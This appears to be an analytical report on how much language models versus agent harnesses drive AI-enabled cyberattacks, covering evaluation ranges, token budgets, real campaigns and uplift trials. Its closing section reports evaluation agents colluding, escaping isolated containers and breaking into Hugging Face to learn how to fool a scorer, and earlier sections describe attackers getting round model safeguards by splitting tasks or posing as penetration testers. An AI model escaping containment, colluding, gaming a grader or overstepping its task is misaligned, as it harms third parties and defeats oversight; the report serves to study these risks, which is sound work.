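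The reported gains for GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 are also too high, because the researchers left out tasks that the programming harness's safety rules had blocked in all three attempts. If those tasks count as failures, Codex lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 2.5 points and Claude Code raised Sonnet 5's by only 2. The choice of model made a larger difference. In the simple loop, success rates ranged from 27.6 to 42.4 per cent across five models.

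Defences mattered more than the harness or the model. The researchers switched on security controls, such as checks on software signatures, for 128 of the tasks. Success rates fell by 13 to 30 percentage points, and no model succeeded on more than 13.3 per cent of these tasks. The agents often treated a blocked action as an ordinary error and repeated it with small changes.

### Why the harness effects differ

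The length of the task probably explains much of the disagreement. Running GPT-5 in ARTEMIS rather than CyAgent helped far more on a network of 8,000 machines than on single-machine puzzles. A supervisor and a to-do list are most useful when an agent has many leads to follow and can lose track of them.

Harnesses also differ in how much of the attack they carry out themselves. Incalmo includes working exploits, so it can make up for a model that cannot write them. Claude Code and Codex provide general programming tools and leave the security decisions to the model. Booz Allen's unnamed harness could resemble either kind, so it is hard to predict whether its effect on Sonnet would carry over to another network.

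The gain from a specialized harness also depends on how well models perform in a plain one. Incalmo showed a large gain over a plain harness in which the models of the time nearly always failed. As newer models do more of the work in a plain harness, Incalmo's code adds less.

Chen and colleagues' 65 further tasks, in which agents had to work across several machines, could test the first of these explanations. GLM-5.2 ran commands on at least one target in 67.7 per cent of them, but on every target in only 33.8 per cent. The researchers ran these tasks only in the simple loop. If ARTEMIS helps mainly by keeping long operations on track, it should raise success on them by more than the few points that Claude Code and Codex added on single machines.

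## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models on the same simulated networks with much the same simple harness, so its results show how much a better model helps in a long attack when the harness changes little. AISI has also measured the effect of the token budget, which many other tests change along with the harness.

### The Last Ones

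The Last Ones is a cyber range in which an agent starts with access to a company's network and has to gain full control of it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has four sections and about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range's designers arranged the vulnerabilities so that each one leads to the next. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

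Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, GPT-5.5 had also finished 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10.

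The improvement from three successes to six is probably real, so two tests of "Mythos Preview" may not have tested the same model. The rise alone could be luck, because two models that each had a 45 per cent chance of finishing would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs of a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. No model had completed that range before, and the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

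McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the fullest description of the institute's harness in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. For tests in software, mathematics and medicine, they used "ReAct", a basic loop of reasoning and tool use, with a command line and Python for tasks that required tools. Their data on The Last Ones came from earlier runs that used a nearly identical procedure. They deliberately kept the methods simple to establish a lower limit on what the models could do.

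A simple harness can leave the cause of a failure unclear. On this range, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from the record of the model's progress whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan over a long period. A supervisor and a to-do list like those in ARTEMIS might help with planning, but they would not supply a missing skill.

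### The token budget as a third factor

Each run of The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. The harness resends the history at every turn, so a run whose history averages 100,000 tokens could last at most 1,000 turns.

A run that long would overflow the context window if the harness did not condense the history, which is called compaction. In McFadyen and colleagues' harness, whenever the history passes 130,000 tokens, the model summarises the earlier turns and the harness replaces them with the summary. The agent can then keep using the machines and passwords it has found, but it loses anything the summary leaves out. Compaction is part of the harness, but a model could not use most of a large budget without it, so the harness and the budget are hard to separate completely.

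In March 2026 the institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study of larger token budgets. It reports that about 8 per cent of its tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. These were self-contained hacking tasks, not whole networks.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

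S(b) ≈ a + c × log₂(b),

where b is the number of tokens and c is the gain from each doubling. To illustrate the stakes, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The budget has doubled about 4.6 times, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent.

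Runs were affordable even with a limit of 50 million tokens, costing around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular proposes judging budgets by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is very high when the budget is tiny, because almost no attempts succeed, and it rises again when the budget is very large, because much of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker would aim for the budget in between that has the lowest cost per success.

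How a harness divides the token budget also matters. AISI's *More compute, more capability* states that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A single run of 100 million tokens could therefore have succeeded where four runs of 25 million would all have failed. For a short task, several fresh attempts might be better.

The institute also found that agents need more tokens for longer tasks. It compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. When the human time doubled, the tokens needed rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these most resemble a real intrusion.

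Extra tokens do not help with every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget on one software benchmark from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

### Newer models gain more from a larger budget

The institute often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model.

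The 14-hour figure is very rough. In May the longest task in AISI's collection took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. AISI also said in May that it could not calculate a horizon for the best models with larger token budgets because they succeeded too often. The direction is clearer than the exact size. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task.

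McFadyen and colleagues studied where the gains came from on 71 hacking tasks and found that newer models solved harder tasks, solved them more reliably, and used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. On The Last Ones, three of the five models they studied were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because it lacked the ability to get further. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also stopped improving, but only after completing most of the steps.

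How much the model matters therefore depends on the token budget. Two models in the same harness can perform similarly with 2.5 million tokens and very differently with 50 million. AISI says it could not precisely separate the effect of harness design from that of the model. But the older and newer models ran in the same type of harness, so the newer models' better use of extra tokens probably comes from the models themselves.

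### Zero Energy

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to complete, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had completed the range the first time it was used.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company with valuable commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate Active Directory systems, for office work, administration and research. The protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automatic endpoint protection, which blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route for the attacker. The UK's National Cyber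 Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Each agent started on an attacking machine with a connection to the network but no login. It had to obtain the password hash of the research network's main administrator. A password hash is a scrambled password that an attacker can sometimes use in place of the original.

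| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many ordinary criminals could afford these costs if they could get the model without its safeguards.

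Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a model with a 78 per cent chance of success would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards of all three models, so refusals by those safeguards don't explain the gap either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had not identified, and that its successful runs cost substantially less at the same price per token.

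Both Astra models have perfect scores, so the range can no longer distinguish them by success rate. But GPT-6.2 Astra took just over a third as long and cost about two fifths as much as the other.

A misconfigured router in the range made the attack easier than the institute had intended. It let an agent make its connections look as if they came from inside the network, so the agent could reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the ones that faced outwards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute calls this a position of assumed compromise. The runs are therefore poor evidence about breaking in from outside, but they are better evidence about the difference between models, since Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

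No person or AI system watched for the intruder and responded. The institute had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines also lacked software updates from September onwards. On the other hand, the network lacked the real users and forgotten old systems that make many companies easier to attack. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably take over any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

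Help Net Security's account of the technical report does not name the harness, but it reports the institute's view that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. This suggests that the institute had not tried to build the best possible harness for the task. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), the institute also said that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup. If all three models ran in the same harness, the result is strong evidence that the choice of model mattered in that harness, though Sol might still have finished in a better one.

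### What better harnesses added in AISI's own tests

The institute has also kept the model fixed and changed the harness. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two weeks of work on a harness for cyber tasks. Researchers improved its command-line tool, its handling of long tasks and its instructions, adding some on known attack patterns. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a leading model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

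The best harness also needed only about 13 per cent of the tokens that an unoptimised harness did to reach a success rate of 25 per cent. At that success rate, switching to the best harness had the same effect as increasing the token budget almost eightfold, or doubling it about three times.

The *Trends Report* is unclear about how well these gains would carry over to new tasks. Its main text says performance improved on a "development set", while a caption says the researchers used a separate development set for their experiments. If they tuned the harness on the same tasks they used to score it, the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

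Even so, ten points is a large gain for two weeks of work. The success rate of the best models on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in late 2023 to 50 per cent about two years later. The harness work added roughly a quarter as many points as those two years of progress. The comparison is crude because the tasks were different and some of the progress may have come from better harnesses.

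The *Trends Report*'s most striking evidence that the harness matters comes from software engineering. The institute compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best harness built by outside developers. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. For most of the period, even a new model in the simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. If cyber attacks followed the same pattern, an attacker would have done better to keep the old model in its good harness than to switch to the new model in a simple loop.

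By late 2025 the gap had begun to close, and other software results show a similar gap narrowing. AISI could not say why. Harnesses might help new models less, but the benchmark was also close to saturation, and developers may have needed more time to build good harnesses for the latest models.

### Do newer models take over the harness's work?

One explanation for the narrowing gap is that newer models do things that a harness used to do for them. The institute's tests offer some support for this. The institute found that older models usually stopped benefiting from larger budgets because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long periods. ARTEMIS is designed to correct these weaknesses with a supervisor, notes and fresh sessions. Newer models kept making progress for much longer in a simple loop.

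The Astra models also took over some of the work of supplying tools. In Zero Energy they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. By contrast, Incalmo's programmers had written its exploits and actions in advance. Schneier's remark that Fable stood out for working without a sophisticated harness also suggests that models can do some of the work a harness would otherwise do.

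But a model can't take over everything the harness does. The harness still has to run any tool the model writes and return the result. When the model summarises its own work, the harness has to request the summary and replace the old history with it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours, and ordinary software had to keep calling the model throughout. A strong model can do without mainly the specialised parts of a harness, such as expert instructions and ready-made attacks.

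Even when a model succeeds in a simple harness, a better harness may still improve the result. Some evidence suggests that stronger models gain more from a better harness, whereas they should gain less if models were taking over all of the harness's useful work. On ExploitBench, automatic nudges helped Mythos Preview get outside the sandbox on more flaws, but did not help GPT-5.5 do so. In the university test of ARTEMIS, the stronger models also seemed to gain more from the better harness.

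These findings may be compatible because different parts of a harness do different things. A library of exploits makes up for missing skill, so it becomes less useful once the model can write its own. Compaction, restarts and nudges let the model keep working. They should become more useful as models improve, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. That would explain why Sonnet 4.5 could complete some attacks without Incalmo's library, while Mythos Preview benefited from prompts to continue.

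The institute described its findings on Zero Energy as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A better harness could not raise GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect success rate on this version of the range, but it could make the attack faster and cheaper. If it saved tokens in the same proportion as the harness in the *Trends Report*, the median run would use about 9.5 million tokens instead of 73.1 million, and cost about $22 instead of $168. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the institute measured that proportion with an older model that may have wasted more tokens. On a network with active defenders, the time saved might matter more, since 15 hours gives them a long time to notice the intruder.

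## What real attackers have used

Real attacks are weak evidence on whether the model or the harness matters more, because the attacker chooses both, as well as the victims, and outsiders see only the traces. Reported intrusions can still show whether less capable models have done serious damage and how much of the work people had to do.

### Claude Code in an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

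The attackers ran Claude Code inside a larger harness of their own. A person entered a target, and the harness divided the attack into small technical tasks for many copies of Claude, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The harness also kept a record of the attack, moved it from one stage to the next and combined the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

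Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. The percentage measures effort, though, and a few minutes choosing a good target or rejecting a bad plan may matter more than hours of scanning. The attackers had to check Claude's results carefully, because it often overstated them and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

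The harness organised the work and also helped the attackers get round Claude's safeguards. It split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and the attackers claimed to be security professionals testing a client's defences. Claude might have refused if a simpler harness had shown it the whole attack at once. A weaker model would probably have invented more results and left people with more to check.

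Anthropic detected the campaign before it released Sonnet 4.5, and even that model could not carry out mostly autonomous attacks in Anthropic's tests. The attackers' harness and judgement may have partly compensated for the model's limits, or the victims' networks may have been easier targets than those in the tests. Anthropic had unusually direct evidence because it could watch how the attackers used its model. But its report doesn't name the victims or the version of Claude, or include technical traces that outsiders could check.

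### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, firewalls that guard the edge of a company's network. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as one person or a small group with low to medium skill, probably motivated by money. The attacker got in through login pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the devices.

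The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which Amazon does not name. The attacker used one to write most of the software and the attack plans, and the other for help inside particular networks. Once, the attacker gave the second service a full map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. Amazon describes a person carrying out these plans with standard tools and AI-written scripts, so the person did much of what an attack harness would do.

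This was enough to do serious damage. The attacker took complete password databases from several organisations and went after their backup servers, which is often a preparation for ransomware. However, attempts at anything beyond the simplest attacks mostly failed. The AI services wrote accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan. In their notes, the attacker described one victim's main systems as "well-protected".

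The first step, trying common passwords on thousands of devices, does not require a language model, so a weaker model would probably have made little difference there. A weaker model might have made more difference later, because the attacker depended on AI to write software. An attack harness that returned each error to the model and let it try again might have got further into some of these networks. Such a harness could not have helped where the victim had installed every relevant update, unless the model could find a new flaw. Amazon's evidence is strong because the attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data on an open server.

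### The July attack on Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described a four-day attack on an Asian government in early July. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, which draws on a Financial Times report, says the attackers compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Up to eight AI agents worked at once. They mapped 21 government systems, ranked possible ways in, and revised the ranking as they learned more. When one method failed, another agent searched the internet for an alternative. The attackers later moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

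The harness combined Hermes and OpenClaw, two free agent programs, neither designed for attacks. Dream could not identify the model, so we can't conclude from this case that a modest one was enough. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by describing the intrusion as an authorised test, but most models have some safeguards, so this does little to identify it.

Dream found the evidence in an archive of 1,395 files. It saw a high probability of a link to China because the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese, but it blamed no particular group or country. Dream did not name the victim, but a person familiar with the case told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July and said the agencies had "handled"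 them. The ministry's confirmation supports the basic story, but not Dream's figures or its description of the attack as autonomous from start to finish.

### ARTEX and cheap models

Investigators of some later attacks did identify the model. Many of these attacks used ARTEX, a free attack harness that appeared in July 2026 and has no model of its own. Its main agent gives tasks to planners and workers, which record their findings in a shared store. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI examined copies run by attackers and found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. According to the FBI, attackers used these models because they are fairly capable, cheap, and have no visible safeguards when the user calls the work penetration testing.

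The table covers four campaigns from the autumn. Its details come from Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, and iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

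| Attacker | Main model in ARTEX | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | DeepSeek | More than 200 targets in 11 days, with further activity inside nine confirmed |
| A suspected lone attacker, against South Korean banks | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | Not named | Unauthorised access to at least 162 customers of the software company ConnectWise |
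| A South Korean gang | Not named | About 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, and seven arrests |

The security company CrowdStrike put the number of Vapor Panda's victims at about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in.

These cases are the best evidence that modest models can do serious damage. In Booz Allen's test, with almost no harness, the slightly older DeepSeek-V4-Flash got into the network but no further. At one pharmaceutical company, Vapor Panda's agent worked its way up to an administrator account with control over the whole organisation. ARTEX probably explains part of that difference, but the newer model, easier targets and human help may also have contributed. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not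 identify, and nobody has reported which model did the hardest steps.

People contributed a good deal to these attacks. Help Net Security reports that Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points and, for an attack on a Greek government body, supplied login keys from an old stolen file. The security company Kaspersky describes a similar split in a separate campaign against schools and universities, which used a different harness, CyberStrikeAI. The attackers broke in by hand and installed the agent about two weeks later. The agent then took control of administrator accounts within three to four days.

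In the ConnectWise case, ordinary software may have carried out the most damaging step, in which case a weaker model would have made no difference to it. The attackers used stolen passwords belonging to ConnectWise's own applications, which many customers trusted. Investigators do not know how the attackers got them. The security firm Huntress noticed that the logins went through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and concluded that a script was working through a list.

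Cost helps explain attackers' choice of model. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single Vapor Panda intrusion. That would cost $35,000 at Anthropic's launch price for Mythos Preview ($25 per million input tokens), but about $150 at the price of the smallest model in AISLE's test ($0.11 per million). Real bills may be lower, because providers often charge less for repeated text, and some attackers don't pay at all. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon found a campaign in which attackers used stolen AI accounts to search for more accounts to steal.

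So the absence of frontier models from most of these attacks does not show that such models would add little. In the Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says that Chinese hackers badly want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get around. By August the firm's researchers had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

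TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. Vapor Panda's list of targets grew too when it adopted ARTEX. Before-and-after comparisons like these measure the combined effect of adopting a model and a harness at once, so we cannot tell from them how much each contributed.

The most serious accusation is also the least certain. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach several government systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denies the accusation. The Asian Age's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in FBI, CIA Breaches Using AI* adds that the extent of the breaches is unclear, and that officials have not established whether they differed much from earlier Chinese espionage.

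All this evidence over-represents careless attackers. Amazon and CrowdStrike learned much of what they know from files that attackers had left publicly accessible. So did Hunt.io, which investigated attacks on government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. It found servers with logs from attackers who used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). A more careful group with a better model would be much less likely to appear in such reports.

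### Skill in place of a harness

A person can do by hand most of what a harness does for a model: run its commands, return the results, remember what has worked and throw out bad ideas. How well this works depends on the person's skill. The FortiGate attacker could run commands and return results but was poor at recovering from failure. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker called knaithe who could recover. Knaithe used Hermes with a DeepSeek model to survey targets, but the automated attack stalled at login barriers. Knaithe then used the survey results to break into servers by hand and steal data. A better harness might have got past the barriers, but knaithe did not need one.

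The breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 is a more damaging example. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a single capable operator directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and improve exploits quickly. Claude Code refused at first, but 40 minutes later the operator had bypassed its safeguards and was using it in a live attack.

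RAND, a research institute, ran a controlled trial for the UK's AI Security Institute to test how much AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants, some novices and some with a technical background, attempted three complete attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to work with AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

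AI access made little measurable difference to whether people finished the attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among those who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The difference in speed was not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion rate.

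A non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero, especially in a trial this small. If 80 participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, and about half of them finished the easiest attack, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points either way. The trial could therefore easily fail to confirm a real gain of 18 points.

AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that the model gave people enough knowledge or encouragement to get started. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of that group had to ask at least three more times.

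The trial suggests that in late 2025 a good model could not turn a novice into a competent attacker. This is compatible with CSIS's argument, based on real cases, that moderately skilled attackers gain most, because they know enough to spot a model's mistakes but used to lack the time or staff for large operations. Novices might gain more in the trial and still do less harm, since getting further into an attack does no damage unless they finish it.

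The FBI now says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. This does not contradict the RAND trial, which used older models and ended six months before ARTEX appeared. Such a change would be large, but the best-documented cases do not settle whether it has happened. Vapor Panda was already a sophisticated group, but iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group, who attributed the ARTEX activity in Google's own report to "unsophisticated skids", meaning low-skilled attackers. Nambiar also said that Google had no evidence yet of fully autonomous attacks. Repeating the RAND trial with some novices using a current model and others using the same model inside ARTEX would show how far a harness can replace skill.

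### The argument from volume

Some security specialists think the main danger is how many targets attackers can try, not whether the model or the harness matters more, because most intruders get in through stolen passwords and old flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company cited by CSIS, found that weaknesses in logins and permissions played a material part in almost 90 per cent of the intrusions it investigated. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that on 30 November 2026 the US cyber security agency, CISA, said harnesses such as ARTEX change neither attackers' methods nor the flaws they target, but let them work faster and against more organisations. Microsoft likewise says that six named groups have used ARTEX to speed up what they already did.

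In the formula for expected damage, this raises the number of attempts but leaves the probability of success unchanged. If this is right, the worst combination for defenders is the cheapest adequate model in any reliable harness, and banning the best models would do little to reduce the damage.

Attackers could make huge numbers of attempts long before they had AI. The FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes QScan, an automated system with a library of more than 200 exploits. On one day in 2024, it processed over two million tasks. In May of that year, the group behind it used one flaw in a security product to take data from more than 300 organisations. The agencies do not mention a language model in their description of QScan.

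Language models have added volume at a later stage, once an intruder is inside a network. Making sense of an unfamiliar network took a skilled person's time until recently. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands are wasted because ARTEX works by noisy trial and error, but one operator can now pursue several intrusions at once, which scanning alone did not make possible. This depends on both the model, which has to choose sensible commands, and the harness, which has to keep track of every network.

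### Where volume fails

Making more attempts doesn't help an attacker if the defence stops all of them. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 password guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations, at up to 2,900 a minute, and every one failed. Account locks blocked almost 98 per cent of them. The FortiGate attacker also failed against well-maintained networks and moved on.

The main reply to the argument from volume is that a new exploit can bypass patches and account locks, which work against known methods. QTFY scanned the US Department of Energy in 2018 and failed to get in. In September 2024 it used previously unknown flaws in a network product against three of the department's laboratories. The advisory does not label that attempt unsuccessful, as it does many of the group's others.

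Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies have a weak password on an exposed login page. An attacker who tries every company can get into those 50, and a faster harness only gets the attacker in sooner. If 400 of the companies use the same firewall and somebody finds a new flaw in it, the attacker can get into all 400 until they install a fix. A model that can write new exploits therefore threatens organisations that are safe from ARTEX and a cheap model. In tests with a fixed harness, models differed most at writing new exploits.

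A new exploit gets an attacker past only one barrier. CSIS points out that the most damaging attacks Mythos Preview built chained several exploits together, and that defenders have a chance to stop such an attack at each step. Separate network sections, limited permissions and good monitoring can contain an intruder who has got past the firewall. This is sound advice, but the newest models got through several such layers in AISI's Zero Energy range, where nobody was watching for intruders.

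The argument from volume also depends on a clearer line between known and new flaws than exists in practice. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to work out the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet installed the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that 88 per cent of intrusions exploiting newly published flaws in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of publication. CrowdStrike says this speed predates the use of frontier AI in vulnerability research. If a model could turn a fix into a working exploit within an hour, attackers would have almost all of those 48 hours to use it, and a harness like ARTEX could attack hundreds of organisations with it before most of them had installed the fix.

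## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the harness as a restraint

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in was a severe test of the claim that a strong harness keeps a powerful model in check.

### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test in which a model must exploit a known flaw and read a secret file. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet access. It could install software from OpenAI's in-house store and was not supposed to have contact with the other agents.

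OpenAI had left out several other safeguards that it uses for its customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The agents did not get the usual instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their risky actions. OpenAI also did not run its monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble on these evaluations.

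The isolation failed. Between 8 and 13 July, agents exchanged messages, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators for six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 made contact with one another and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they warn that these agents made mistakes.

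The agents were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Many had an impossible task. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret the test asks for. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would check whether they had obtained the secret in the intended way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have passed by submitting the secret they already had.

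Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. A few refused, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July. By then, agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company stopped the evaluation, restricted access to the research model and paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors for all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It expects engineers to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

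### Strength relative to the model

OpenAI says it had tested this isolation and found it sound. Defeating it took unusual skill. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. A model that could not find and exploit new flaws might well have failed to escape.

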